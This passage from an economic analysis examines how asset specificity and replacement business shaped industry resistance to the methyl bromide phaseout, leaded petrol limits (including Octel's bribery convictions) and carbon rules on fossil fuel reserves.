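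Methyl bromide, like CFCs, depletes the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol restricted both at around the same time, but the affected assets had different owners. DuPont backed limits on CFCs once it expected to sell substitutes. The makers of methyl bromide fought limits through the 1990s, and their customers then won exemptions that kept the gas in American strawberry fields until 2016. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, attributes much of this contrast to money.

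### What the producers owned

Three companies made most of the world's methyl bromide. Great Lakes Chemical and Albemarle, formerly part of Ethyl Corporation, got their bromine from brine under southern Arkansas, and the Dead Sea Bromine group operated in Israel. TriCal, a California company, applied the gas to growers' fields.

The producers were more specialised than DuPont, but they specialised in bromine generally rather than in methyl bromide. Great Lakes Chemical Corporation's annual filing, *Form 10-K* (2001), lists methyl bromide as one product in one of four business units. The company also sold bromine compounds for flame retardants, photographic film and industrial water treatment. A permit from the state environment agency, ADEQ, shows that Albemarle's plant near Magnolia made bromine compounds in several processing areas. A ban on one product would have left the brine wells with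 most of their value, because the same brine could be used to make the others.

The equipment that turned bromine into methyl bromide was harder to reuse. Lanxess' *Product Safety Assessment* (2017) describes dedicated methyl bromide units at the Great Lakes plant. These units still had some use after the ban, because chemical companies use methyl bromide as a raw material and the treaty exempts fumigation against quarantine pests. EPA's *Registration Review Label Mitigation for Methyl Bromide* (2022) shows that Great Lakes still held an American registration for it in 2022. TriCal's rigs were specific to fumigation, but they could probably inject other fumigants, such as chloropicrin, which suppliers already sold mixed with methyl bromide.

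Methyl bromide was probably a small part of Great Lakes' sales. American consumption in 1991 was 25,528 tonnes, or about 56 million pounds (Federal Register, 2015). If Great Lakes had sold all of it at an assumed price of $2 a pound, it would have taken in about $113 million. That estimate includes competitors' sales but leaves out exports. It is less than 5% of the company's 1995 revenue, when it still owned the leaded-petrol company Octel. CorpWatch's *Great Lakes Chemical Corporation*, a hostile profile by a campaign group, puts that revenue at $2.4 billion. Albemarle and Dead Sea Bromine were smaller companies, so methyl bromide may have been a larger share of their sales. But unless that share was far larger, exposure explains the producers' resistance no better than it explains DuPont's.

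Sales may understate what the producers had to lose. CorpWatch, citing the trade magazine Chemical Week, describes methyl bromide as a by-product of making a flame retardant. If this is right, the gas cost very little to make and most of its price was profit. A ban would also have forced the companies to pay to destroy the gas or change their process. However, the dedicated units in Arkansas suggest that producers made at least some of it deliberately.

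### Nothing to sell instead

The bromine companies lacked a replacement business. This clearly affected the treaty's technical committees, which advise governments on how quickly users can give up each chemical and draw many of their experts from industry. The committees on CFCs had come close to agreeing on a complete phaseout, and their members helped to solve the problems with substitutes.

The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, with 65 members in 1994, was bitterly divided. Gareau draws on a history of the treaty by Edward Parson, who reports that the manufacturers on the committee had no plans to market alternatives. They and many users pressed for a finding that no alternatives existed, and they attacked the committee's report when it came out. The report had concluded that less than a tenth of 1991 use lacked viable alternatives. Jonathan Banks, the committee's co-chair, wrote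 that the industry "produces no alternatives and therefore has no business interest in alternatives". According to Parson, the organisers met the kind of obstruction they had expected from CFC producers in 1989 but had not met then.

Governments with producers to protect took the same side. In 1992 the United States proposed a phaseout by 2000 for industrial countries. France and Israel opposed any international restriction, and Israel wanted to wait until 1995 even to discuss a phaseout. The parties settled for a freeze.

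The contrast between methyl bromide and CFCs is good evidence that replacement business matters more than the share of sales, although the two chemicals differed in other ways. Consumers had turned against CFC sprays well before the treaty, and they could easily buy a roll-on deodorant instead. Shoppers couldn't tell whether strawberries had been grown in soil treated with methyl bromide, so its producers had less reason than DuPont to worry about their reputations.

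The science was also less settled. Scientists rate each chemical's effect on ozone relative to that of CFC-11, which scores 1. They first gave methyl bromide a score of 0.7, but by 1997 the committee was using 0.4. Morrissey (2004), in *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion and Regulation of Methyl Bromide*, a briefing for Congress, adds that researchers had trouble accounting for all the sources of the gas. They attributed nearly a third of emissions to farming, perhaps another third to other human causes such as burning vegetation and car exhaust, and some of the rest to the oceans. The producers were right that early estimates had been too high, but the revised score was still twice the 0.2 threshold above which the American Clean Air Act required a phaseout.

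The main account of how the producers used this uncertainty comes from opponents. CorpWatch's *Methyl Bromide Working Group* describes a Washington lobby that represented the three big producers and TriCal. It says the group spent millions of dollars on a joint study with the Department of Agriculture that disputed official findings, and it quotes the group's chief lobbyist, Peter Sparber, telling growers in January 1995 that they had an increasingly good chance of using the gas well beyond 2001. The group did not publish a membership list, so CorpWatch identified its members from other sources. If the account is accurate, it fits the prediction that diversified firms resist more readily when they can do so out of public view. The group had good reason to recruit growers, who had more at stake and made more sympathetic witnesses.

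### What the growers stood to lose

About half of US methyl bromide use in 1991 was on Florida tomatoes and California strawberries. Fumigation lets a grower plant strawberries in the same field every year instead of rotating crops to let soil diseases die out. The land could grow other crops, but a ban threatened the extra income from growing strawberries so intensively, and the value of skills and equipment suited to this way of farming.

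A small loss of yield can be a large loss of profit. Suppose a grower sells $100 of strawberries and spends $90 to produce them. If the yield falls by 5% and nothing else changes, sales drop to $95 and the profit is cut in half. But if every grower has the same problem, strawberries become scarcer and the price goes up. With a 4% higher price, sales would be $98.80 and the profit $8.80. (All these figures are invented.)

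Decanio and Norman (2005), in *Economics of the "Critical Use" of Methyl Bromide under the Montreal Protocol*, estimated that similar market effects would make users' losses smaller than governments claimed when requesting exemptions. They concluded that the phaseout could go ahead with considerably fewer exemptions.

But the price will not rise much if foreign growers can fill the gap. American growers complained that growers in developing countries, some of them direct competitors, could use methyl bromide until 2015. DuPont had raised a similar objection to a rule that bound only American companies. The growers' argument was stronger against Mexico than against China. China replaced the United States in 2003 as the largest supplier of frozen strawberries to Japan, but Gareau notes that its growers used very little methyl bromide, so their advantage must have come mainly from something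 else.

In 1993 EPA set 2001 as the end date for American production, but the treaty later settled on 2005 for industrial countries. Congress accepted the complaint and moved the American date to 2005 in October 1998. Users then asked for 2015, the date for developing countries, but did not get it.

### How the critical-use exemption worked

In 1997 the treaty parties agreed that a country could keep using methyl bromide after the ban where it considered the use critical. The government had to find that losing the gas would cause a "significant market disruption" and that users had no technically and economically feasible alternative. For CFCs, an exempted use had to be essential for health, safety or the functioning of society, a test that strawberry growing could hardly have met.

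A round of exemptions took about three years. Growers sent EPA data on their use of the gas and the cost of alternatives. EPA reviewed the applications with the Department of Agriculture, and the State Department nominated the uses it supported. The technical committee made a recommendation, the treaty parties settled on an amount by consensus, and EPA issued allowances, each permitting one kilogram of new production or imports. In the 2016 round, EPA divided them in proportion to past business among Great Lakes, Albemarle, TriCal and ICL-IP America, which belonged to the same group as Dead Sea Bromine. A shrinking supply should have raised the price, as it did for CFCs, so the exemptions probably helped the producers as well as the growers.

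In 2003 the United States asked to use 39% as much methyl bromide in 2005 as it had in 1991, and the other parties put off a decision. An American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported such agreements. Gareau treats this as a threat to leave the treaty. The delegate's words are vaguer, but Morrissey reports that some members of Congress openly threatened to leave. In 2004 the parties agreed to 37%.

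| Year | US amount (tonnes) | Share of 1991 level | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 25,528 | 100% | Consumption before controls |
| 2005 | about 9,400 | 37% | Exempted use |
| 2007 | over 5,000 | about 20% | Exempted use |
| 2014 | 442 | 1.7% | Exempted production and imports |
| 2016 | 141 | 0.6% | Allowances for production and imports |

The treaty had limited industrial countries to 30% of their 1991 level in 2003 and 2004. The American exemption in the first year of the "ban" was therefore larger than the previous year's limit on new supplies, though part of the exempted amount could come from old stocks.

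The technical committee reported in 2003 that strawberry and tomato growers had workable alternatives for all their uses. The American government relied instead on studies of particular sites and on work by economists at the University of California, Davis, which the California Strawberry Commission helped to fund. Gareau regards the result as protection for American growers against foreign competition. The funding is a reason for caution about the economists' estimates, but soils and pests differ from place to place, so a treatment that works in one field may fail in another.

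Having feasible alternatives is much the same as having low asset specificity, so the exemption went to those who could show that they could not switch. This gave growers a reason not to look for alternatives, since finding a good one would weaken their own application. Wolverton, in *Retrospective evaluation of costs associated with methyl bromide critical use exemptions*, notes that a major purpose of the long phaseout was to give users time to develop substitutes. In 1997 the technical committee had accused industry of working to preserve the status quo instead. Specificity depends partly on what owners expect the government to do. DuPont looked harder for substitutes when it expected a limit, and growers who expected exemptions had less reason to look.

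### How the exemptions ended

American nominations covered seventeen sectors for 2006 and one for 2017. Demand fell too. In 2014 users bought 356 of the 442 tonnes that companies had made or imported for them, leaving the first surplus since 2009.

By 2016 the parties allowed the United States only two critical uses, California strawberries and cured pork. They approved up to 235 tonnes, which EPA reduced to 141 tonnes by subtracting old stocks and leftovers. Almost all of that was for strawberries, to give growers more time to switch to chloropicrin. EPA nominated no field uses for 2017.

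Florida tomato and strawberry growers, California almond growers and the Golf Course Superintendents Association all applied for exemptions to keep using methyl bromide in 2016. EPA rejected their applications because it considered their alternatives feasible. The exemptions ended partly because some growers had adapted and partly because the government no longer accepted that the rest were unable to.

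*Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012) compares the industry's forecasts with what happened in California. As strawberry growers used less of the gas, their yields, acreage, exports, revenues and market share all rose, despite a recession and more imports from Mexico. These results show that the industry's forecasts were much too pessimistic for a gradual phaseout, in which exemptions spared growers a sudden change. The phaseout may still have cost growers money, because they might have done even better with unlimited methyl bromide. Growers even managed without iodomethane, a substitute that California approved in 2010 and that disappeared from the American market in 2012.

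## Leaded petrol: Ethyl, DuPont and Octel

Leaded petrol allows a different comparison, because the companies that made lead additives sold almost the same product but depended on it to very different degrees. It was a sideline for DuPont. Ethyl Corporation started with lead additives and then bought businesses in other industries. Associated Octel, a British maker, got about four-fifths of its sales from lead additives when its American parent floated it as a separate company in 1998. Octel's managers bribed foreign officials to keep those officials' countries buying the additives.

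### What tetraethyl lead does

Petrol that burns too early in an engine causes a rattling called knock, which wastes fuel. Tetraethyl lead slows the combustion, so a small amount lets an engine do the same work on less petrol. Refiners had other ways to prevent knock, which a judge reviewed in *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al* (1981), a pricing case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator. Refiners could refine their crude oil further, but would get less petrol from each barrel. Lead therefore became more valuable to them when oil prices rose in the 1970s, just as the government began to restrict it.

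The lead additive is flammable, explosive and very poisonous. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed Ethyl in 1924 to sell it, and DuPont, which controlled General Motors, manufactured it. *DuPont's Duplicity* (Moore, 1990), a hostile magazine article, recounts that the additive poisoned so many workers that year that the companies abruptly withdrew it. A panel appointed by the Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

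A plant for making tetraethyl lead had little other use. According to Octel's annual filing for 1998, about 98% of tetraethyl lead sold went into petrol for cars, so a plant had almost no other market. Converting it to make something else would presumably have meant cleaning out the lead first. Other lead makers also had little demand for a second-hand plant. American producers had spare capacity for much of the 1970s, and no new company had entered their market for over 15 years. Octel responded to falling demand by closing its French and Italian operations in 1996 and one of its three British lead plants in 1998, though it found a buyer for the Italian plant.

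The lead additive makers also found little business to replace their lost sales. Refiners gave up lead by installing more refining equipment or by blending in ethanol and the compound MTBE, and they bought most of these from other suppliers. Ethyl had developed a manganese additive, MMT, but in the 1970s it was in short supply and cost refiners more to use than lead.

### How much each company depended on lead

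The FTC opened its pricing case with a 1979 complaint, *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation, et al*, which gives sales for all four American makers. Octel's figures come from its 1998 filing and from Innospec's results for the third quarter of 2003 (Octel renamed itself Innospec in 2006).

| Company | Period | Lead sales | Total sales | Lead share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont | 1977 | over $200 million | $9.4 billion | about 2% |
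| PPG Industries | 1977 | over $75 million | $2.5 billion | about 3% |
| Ethyl | 1977 | over $200 million | $1.2 billion | about 17% |
| Nalco Chemical | 1977 | over $75 million | $445 million | about 17% |
| Octel | 1998 | | | 79% |
| Octel | July–September 2003 | $76.4 million | $123.3 million | 62% |

The shares for 1977 are rough and probably too low, because the FTC gave only minimum figures for lead and counted only US sales. Lead may also have made up a larger share of profits than of sales. Four companies were the only sellers in the American market, and the FTC accused them of pricing practices that discouraged competition, though an appeals court later overturned its order against them.

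By 1977 Ethyl already made most of its sales from products other than lead. Nalco, a much smaller company, depended on lead about as heavily as Ethyl did. Lead accounted for 2% of DuPont's sales, about the same share as CFCs ten years later.

### The American phasedown

In 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol in stages to protect public health. All four makers of lead additives sued, along with the National Petroleum Refiners Association. In *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the D.C. Circuit had to interpret a law that let the EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" health. The companies argued that this required proof of actual harm. The EPA replied that a significant risk was enough.

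The companies nearly overturned the rules in court. A panel of three judges struck them down in January 1975, but the full court set that decision aside in March (*Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). It reheard the case in May and upheld the rules by five votes to four in March 1976. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal that June. At the time, about 90% of American petrol still contained lead, although most new cars had catalytic converters, which need unleaded fuel.

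DuPont joined the suit even though lead was a very small part of its business, so diversification did not prevent opposition. DuPont's CFC business was of roughly similar size, but the company later supported a limit on CFCs, which offered it far more to sell than a limit on lead did. This fits the idea that replacement business affects a firm's stance more than its exposure does. However, DuPont also fought CFC controls in the 1970s, so some of the difference may come from the period.

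Joining a lawsuit is better evidence of a company's stance than of its effort, because companies can spend very different amounts on the same case. In the Environmental Law Reporter's list of counsel from 1975, DuPont and PPG, the two companies least dependent on lead, shared a law firm, while Ethyl and Nalco each had their own. This is a small hint that the companies more dependent on lead put more effort into the case, but companies share lawyers for many reasons.

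### Leaving the business

In 1985 the EPA cut the limit on lead in leaded petrol further, from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams that July and 0.1 grams in January 1986. This reduction of more than 90% left the additive with little future in the United States, and its makers pursued different strategies over the next decade.

DuPont sold its petroleum additives business to Octel in 1994, according to Innospec's company timeline. Ethyl stopped making lead additives at about the same time but kept selling them. A 1998 FTC press release describes an agreement, made between October 1993 and March 1994, under which Ethyl would end production and Octel would supply it with a limited volume for resale. The FTC objected that the deal reduced competition and, through *In the Matter of Ethyl Corporation* (1998), made Ethyl change the terms. Later that year Octel and Ethyl agreed to market lead additives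 together everywhere except North America and the European Union. Ethyl's customers and transport network evidently still had some value after its factories had become worthless for making lead additives.

Ethyl had been investing in other industries for decades. Albemarle Paper Company bought Ethyl in 1962 and took its name. The combined company then bought businesses in plastics, aluminium and bromine chemicals, and in 1982 a life insurer. Lead was its most established business, and a shrinking market needs few new factories, so lead profits probably paid for a good part of these purchases.

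Buying other businesses reduces a company's exposure to regulation but doesn't necessarily change its stance. Ethyl was well diversified by the mid-1970s and still took the EPA to the Supreme Court. Even a company that accepts its product is finished can have good reason to fight hard for a delay. For Ethyl, every extra year of lead sales could pay for more acquisitions.

### Octel after the rich countries banned lead

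Octel's owners changed as lead declined. Five oil companies, including Shell and BP, bought its forerunner in 1948. Great Lakes Chemical, one of the bromine producers that later fought limits on methyl bromide, took control in 1989. Bromine was useful to a lead company because a bromine compound in the finished additive helped carry the lead out of the engine.

Octel's lead sales exceeded $540 million in 1993, according to the FTC's 1998 complaint against the company. This was a little under a quarter of Great Lakes' reported revenue in 1995. In May 1998 Great Lakes spun off Octel, giving its shareholders one Octel share for every four Great Lakes shares they held. Immediately afterwards, the same shareholders owned the same plants, but through a company with little other business. Exposure to lead had roughly tripled at the company level, although the shareholders' own wealth was no more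 tied to lead than before. If exposure made Octel fight harder after the spin-off, it was probably because its managers no longer had a larger company to rely on.

Octel was by then making about 80% of the world's tetraethyl lead. Its chief executive, Dennis Kerrison, told shareholders in Octel Corp.'s *Annual Report 1998* that "our main business is declining, and it's not coming back". Octel would use the profits to build up other products. Lead volumes had been falling by about 12% a year since 1990, and management expected them to fall by about 15% a year, which would halve the business in a little over four years.

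The decline made delay unusually valuable. Octel generated $238 million in cash from its operations in 1998, yet the shares held by outside investors were worth only $184 million in March 1999. Debts and clean-up costs would explain some of that low valuation, but investors clearly expected the cash to run out. When most of a company's value lies in the next few years, keeping one large customer for another five years can increase that value substantially.

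### Bribery in Indonesia and Iraq

Indonesia was one of those customers. It had planned to stop using leaded petrol in 2000 but took until 2005 or 2006. In November 2006 a colleague told Paul Jennings, Kerrison's successor as chief executive, in an email that Octel had sold 28,390 tons, worth $277 million, to Indonesia since the start of 2000 (quoted in Peeples, *Corrupt Executives Sent To Prison For Pumping Toxic Leaded Fuel Overseas*, 2014).

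Octel had been paying Indonesian officials for much of that time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company in March 2010. The SEC's complaint (2010) describes a bonus for one official of $40 a tonne on orders above 4,000 tonnes and $50 a tonne on orders above 5,000. The additive sold for roughly $10,000 a tonne, so the bonus was about half a per cent of the price. In May 2004 an employee of Octel's Indonesian agent reported that the agent was trying to stop a switch to unleaded petrol planned for the following January, and might need extra money for "Lead Defense activities".

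In Iraq, Octel sold lead to state refineries under the United Nations' Oil for Food programme, which let the government use oil revenue to buy humanitarian supplies. Octel paid kickbacks of 10% on three of five contracts. It kept paying officials at the oil ministry after the programme ended. In 2006 and 2007 it gave its Iraqi agent $155,000 to make sure a field trial of MMT failed, and the agent later reported that the trial had failed.

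| | Iraq, Oil for Food | Iraq, 2004–07 | Indonesia, 2000–05 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bribes paid | $1.9 million | $1.6 million | $2.9 million | $6.3 million |
| Further bribes promised | $2.0 million | $0.9 million | | $2.9 million |
| Revenue from the contracts | $45.8 million | $82.3 million | $48.6 million | $176.7 million |
| Profit from the contracts | $23.1 million | $15.4 million | $21.5 million | $60.1 million |

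Estimates of the Indonesian bribes differ. The Independent's *British chemical firm Innospec fined for Indonesia bribes* puts them at more than $8.5 million, about three times the SEC's figure. Judge Andrew Goymer, whose sentencing remarks appear in Vitou and Kovalevsky's *Supersize me* (2014), thought nobody could work out the total because some of the money paid to agents was for legitimate work.

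It is also unclear how much of Octel's $277 million came from bribery. The SEC linked only $48.6 million of Indonesian revenue to the payments. Refineries and cars take time to adapt, so Indonesia would probably have bought some lead after 2000 even without the bribes. Goymer accepted that the change to unleaded petrol could not be immediate, but he found that the company had used this as an excuse and that its actions had directly caused the delay.

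Innospec pleaded guilty in March 2010 to twelve counts in the United States, including wire fraud and conspiracy to bribe, and its British subsidiary pleaded guilty to bribing Indonesian officials. According to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse, the company settled with American and British authorities for $40.2 million, about two-thirds of the profit it made on the contracts. The judge who imposed the British part of the fine called it "wholly inadequate" but did not want to bankrupt the company. A company with few other assets may therefore have less to fear from a fine, because courts are reluctant to impose one it cannot pay.

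The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd* records the convictions of four former executives. Jennings and the business director, David Turner, pleaded guilty in 2012. A jury convicted Kerrison and a regional sales director, Miltiades Papachristos, in 2014. Kerrison received four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three. Jennings received two years, Papachristos 18 months, and Turner a suspended sentence. An American court sentenced the company's agent in Iraq to 30 months in prison, and Indonesian courts jailed a former director of the state oil company and the owner of the firm that had paid him.

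### Did dependence on lead cause the bribery?

Weak oversight made the bribery easier and can explain why nobody stopped it, but it doesn't explain why managers wanted to pay bribes. The SEC accused Innospec of failing to maintain proper controls over its payments and of recording bribes as commissions and legal fees. But senior managers approved many of the payments, and in a release on Jennings, the SEC alleges that bribery came up at his 2005 performance review.

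A few dishonest individuals do not fully explain the bribery either, because it continued under two chief executives. Jennings claimed that the chairman had told him this was how the company had always worked. Goymer found that Kerrison had not started the corruption but had let it continue. Kerrison had been in charge since 1996, so the bribery may have begun before the 1998 flotation. If it did, the jump in Octel's exposure that year cannot have caused it.

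Pressure from customers is a better alternative explanation for Octel's payments, at least in Iraq. The Iraqi government demanded 10% from suppliers under the Oil for Food programme, and a United Nations inquiry found that more than 2,000 companies had made illicit payments. Many of them sold products that no government was trying to ban. The attempts to delay Indonesia's ban and spoil the MMT trial are stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because they were meant to preserve a market for lead.

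Even there, Octel's dependence on lead is hard to separate from its dominance of the market. Suppose that delaying a ban is worth $10 million in profit to all lead makers together. A company with 80% of the market can expect about $8 million of that, while a company with a third of the market, such as DuPont in the 1970s, can expect only about $3.3 million and may prefer to let its competitors pay to fight the ban. The larger company would have the stronger incentive even if lead were a tiny part of its business. Octel had come to dominate the market partly because less dependent companies had left it, so the firm most dependent on a product will often also be the dominant one.

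DuPont, Ethyl and Octel differed in how long they stayed in the lead business, roughly in the order their exposure to it predicts. But one company's crimes cannot show that dependence makes firms more likely to break the law. Testing that would require comparing the company with other firms that relied on a single product line in declining industries, including those that closed their plants without paying bribes.

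Goymer said the company prolonged the use of lead both for profit and to gain time to develop an alternative. Kerrison had promised shareholders a similar plan in 1998, and by late 2003 lead had fallen from 79% of sales to 62%. Octel was becoming less dependent on lead while it was paying officials to keep buying it, and it needed the income from lead to make that change. In 2014, the year Kerrison went to prison, Innospec was still selling lead for car petrol in Algeria.

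## Coal and oil companies: how much of their value lies in reserves

Octel used its income from lead to build up its business in other chemicals. Coal and oil companies have a harder task, because most of what they own is fuel they have not yet dug up or pumped out. The environmental writer Bill McKibben argued in 2012 that this explains their long fight against carbon rules. He calls reserves the companies' "primary asset" in a passage reprinted by Trellis, a business news site. The companies do depend on their reserves, but their share prices depend far more on the fuel they will sell in the next ten or fifteen years than on the rest.

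### Valuing a reserve

Proved reserves are the quantities a company is reasonably certain it can recover at current prices and with current methods. Atanasova and Schwartz (2019), in *Stranded Fossil Fuel Reserves and Firm Value*, distinguish developed reserves, which can be recovered from existing wells, from undeveloped reserves, which first require new wells or other large spending. Because the definition depends on prices, a fall in the oil price can reduce a company's proved reserves even if the amount of oil in the ground stays the same.

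To value a reserve, an investor estimates each year's output, multiplies it by the expected price minus the cost of extraction, and discounts the result. Discounting allows for the return that the investor could have earned elsewhere while waiting. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar of profit next year is worth 91 cents today, and a dollar in forty years is worth about 2 cents. With r as the discount rate and t as the number of years from now:

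value = sum over all years of (price − cost) × output ÷ (1 + r)^t

Suppose a company sells the same amount of oil every year for 40 years and makes $100 million a year from it. At a 10% discount rate, those profits are worth $978 million today. The first ten years account for $614 million of that, or 63%, and the first fifteen account for 78%. The last twenty years account for half of the oil but only 13% of the value. With a lower discount rate, later years would make up a larger share of the value.

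| Discount rate | Value from first 10 years | Value from first 15 years | Value from years 16–40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 78% | 22% |
| 6% | 49% | 65% | 35% |
| 3% | 37% | 52% | 48% |

If a rule stopped all sales after year 15, it would strand 62.5% of the company's reserves but, at a 10% discount rate, only 22% of its value. A large share of the world's reserves can therefore be unburnable while a much smaller share of market value is at risk.

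The loss would be larger if demand weakened before the cut-off. If oil sells for $60 a barrel and costs $40 to produce, a 10% fall in price removes 30% of the profit. If the price is that low for all fifteen years and the cut-off also applies, the company loses 46% of its value. If it also owes lenders a quarter of its original value, its shareholders lose 61%.

In 2013, analysts at the bank HSBC estimated a similar range, with 40–60% of share value at risk from lower demand and prices. *Science and the stock market* (Griffin, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) applies that range to the world's 200 largest energy companies, but Atanasova and Schwartz describe it as a result for six companies: Shell, BP, Total, Statoil, Eni and BG.

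The fall in Shell's share price in 2004 is a rough check on the arithmetic. According to Atanasova and Schwartz, Shell cut its estimate of proved reserves by 28% that January, and its shares fell 12% over the next three to four weeks. Some of that fall was probably due to lost trust in the managers, since the oil was still in the ground.

People who doubt that fossil fuel shares are overvalued rely on the same reasoning. Atanasova and Schwartz cite Daniel Yergin and Elena Pravettoni, who argue that 80% of the market value of large oil companies reflects reserves that will be sold within five to ten years. That is more than the 63% in the example, but about right for a company with only fifteen years of oil left.

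### How much fuel is unburnable

A carbon budget is the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit without exceeding a chosen temperature limit. *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming* (McGlade and Ekins, 2015) uses a budget of about 1,100 billion tonnes between 2011 and 2050, which gives at least an even chance of staying below 2°C. Burning all the world's reserves would release about three times as much.

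They then used a model of the world's energy system to work out how much of each fuel would stay in the ground: about a third of oil reserves, half of gas and more than 80% of coal. Capturing the carbon and storing it underground made little difference. Carbon Brief's *Meeting two degree climate target means 80 per cent of world's coal* explains that the technology is expensive, arrives late and takes time to build.

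Welsby, Price and colleagues estimated in *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world* (2021) that nearly 60% of oil and gas and about 90% of coal would have to stay in the ground to meet the 1.5°C limit. Tightening the limit from 2°C to 1.5°C raises this share much more for oil than for coal, because the 2°C limit already ruled out most coal.

A company's share of unburnable reserves can differ widely from the world average. Griffin and colleagues applied McGlade and Ekins' regional percentages to the oil reserves that ExxonMobil disclosed for 2013 and found that 17% would be unburnable, about half the world average. They attribute the generally lower figures for American companies to reserves that lie close to customers. They calculated 82% for the world's listed companies, but the data they used, which the think tank Carbon Tracker published in 2013, include coal and less certain deposits.

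### Estimates of lost value

Mercure and colleagues estimated in 2018 that stranded fossil fuel assets could cost the world $1–4 trillion, and Trellis reports the same range. The range is wide partly because the loss depends on what governments do and on whether low-cost producers keep pumping as demand falls.

In 2022 Semieniuk, Holden, Mercure and seven colleagues made a more detailed estimate for oil and gas in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*. They started from the break-even prices of 43,439 production sites and compared two sets of expectations. In the first, governments keep their 2019 policies and the world warms by about 3.5°C. In the second, Europe and East Asia carry out their plans for net-zero emissions, warming is about 2°C, and low-cost producers in the Middle East sell as much as they can while there is still a market.

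They assumed that investors switch from the first view to the second in 2022. Lower demand reduces the price, and sites that can no longer break even are likely to stop producing. The lost profits over fifteen years, discounted at 6%, total $1.4 trillion. This estimate is probably too low because the horizon is short. In the 40-year example, 35% of the value at that discount rate comes after year 15.

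Semieniuk and Holden also traced the losses through 1.8 million companies to find who would ultimately bear them. Sites in rich (OECD) countries account for 39% of the loss. Oil companies from these countries bear 52%, because they also own fields abroad, and the countries' governments and citizens end up with about 56%. Worldwide, governments bear 34% of the loss and private individuals bear more than half.

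The wealthiest tenth of American households would bear about 82% of the country's share of losses from stranded assets, but this would amount to only 0.4% of their net worth. By contrast, 239 companies would lose more than all their shareholders' equity. Most of the people who own the companies are not heavily exposed, so an oil company that fights regulation desperately is more likely to be serving the interests of its managers, its workers or a government than those of its shareholders. Semieniuk and Holden find that lost revenue, which pays wages and suppliers, is on average four times as large as lost profit.

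*Climate Policy and The Energy Transition* (2026) models how stranding happens over time in an economy where companies decide how much to explore as well as how much to extract. A permanent climate policy reduces the value of additional reserves, so companies explore less and the industry shrinks gradually. A company that expects this can reduce its exposure by running down its reserves without replacing them. The trillion-dollar estimates assume a sudden change of expectations, which would cause owners larger losses.

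### What share prices show

If investors took unburnable carbon seriously, fossil fuel shares should fall on news about it. Griffin and colleagues tested this by examining how share prices reacted to an April 2009 paper in *Nature*, which concluded that less than half of the world's proved reserves could be burned by 2050 under a 2°C limit. Shares in the 63 largest American oil and gas companies fell 1.5–2% over three days, after adjustments for the wider market and the oil price. Newspapers published hundreds of stories on the subject in 2012 and 2013, to which Griffin and colleagues found no immediate reaction and a delayed one of about 0.3% among companies that disclosed reserves.

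The 2009 result is weaker evidence than a sample of 63 companies would normally provide, because all of them reacted to the same event. Griffin and colleagues acknowledge that it loses statistical significance under their strictest correction for this problem. The fall after the scientific paper was also larger than the fall of about 0.5% after news of a possible carbon tax in 2011, which is strange because only the tax would cost the companies money.

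Even if the fall was real, it is hard to interpret. A 2% drop could mean that investors thought a rule that would cost companies 22% of their value had become 9 percentage points more likely, or that one that would cost 46% had become 4 points more likely. Griffin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the small reaction, including that investors expected governments to act slowly, demand for oil in transport to continue and governments to help with carbon storage. They also note that profits more than 20 or 30 years away have little present value, as in the worked example.

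Atanasova and Schwartz compared the market value of 679 North American oil companies (600 in the revised version) with the book value of their assets between 1999 and 2018. Companies with more reserves for their size were worth more. A company with reserves one standard deviation above the average was worth almost 30% more, and this gain came from developed reserves. Fast growth in undeveloped reserves reduced a company's value, by a little over 1% for each standard deviation.

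Investors may dislike undeveloped reserves for reasons unrelated to climate policy. New wells cost money, and managers with spare cash may drill too many. Atanasova and Schwartz found some evidence against this explanation. The penalty for undeveloped reserves was larger for companies with high extraction costs and for reserves in countries with strict climate policies, and it was strong after the Paris Agreement of 2015. Still, the penalty of about 1% is small compared with the 30% that reserves add.

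Investors do seem to price the risk, but only partly. Atanasova and Schwartz cite a study of options, contracts that can insure investors against a fall in share prices, which found that protection against large falls costs more for companies with carbon-intensive businesses. This is what one would expect if investors thought a strict rule unlikely but very damaging. (Their doubts about strict rules may also reflect confidence that the industry will defeat them, in which case calm share prices are partly a result of resistance.)

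### What owners could recover

A coal mine has almost no other use. The company can move its trucks and digging machines to another mine, but the seam is worth nothing if nobody will buy the coal. Closing a mine early also brings forward its clean-up costs. At a discount rate of 10%, a $100 million bill due in thirty years is equivalent to $5.7 million today. If the mine closes now, the company must pay the full $100 million. Salvage value can therefore be negative, which makes specificity more than 100%.

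Oil fields also have few other uses. Companies can move rigs and ships to other sites, but not wells or most pipelines. An empty reservoir can store carbon dioxide, but somebody has to pay for the storage. Griffin and colleagues describe a project in Alberta, where Shell, Chevron and Marathon planned to capture carbon dioxide from an oil-sands plant and bury it 80 kilometres away. Governments were to pay $745 million of the $1.35 billion cost.

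A refinery keeps more of its value because its owner can convert some of the equipment to make fuel from vegetable oil and waste fat, produce more raw material for plastics, or use the tanks and dock to import fuel. These markets are much smaller than the market for petrol and diesel, so they could not absorb every refinery at once.

Drilling skill is the easiest asset to redeploy. Shale gas crews can drill for geothermal heat, and oil geologists can look for places to store carbon. However, much of this skill belongs to employees, who can take it to another employer without compensating the shareholders. The company keeps its patents, data and experienced teams. A climate rule may therefore threaten an oil engineer much less than her employer.

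Some owners also expect compensation. Green, in *It's Time To Target The Political Power Of Polluters* (2026), describes investment treaties that let foreign companies take a government to arbitration over rules that hurt their investments. The average award to a fossil fuel company is $600 million, five times the average for other industries. The Australian mining magnate Clive Palmer moved assets to a Singapore company so he could sue his own country as a foreign investor, but lost the case.

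### Coal producers, oil majors and producer states

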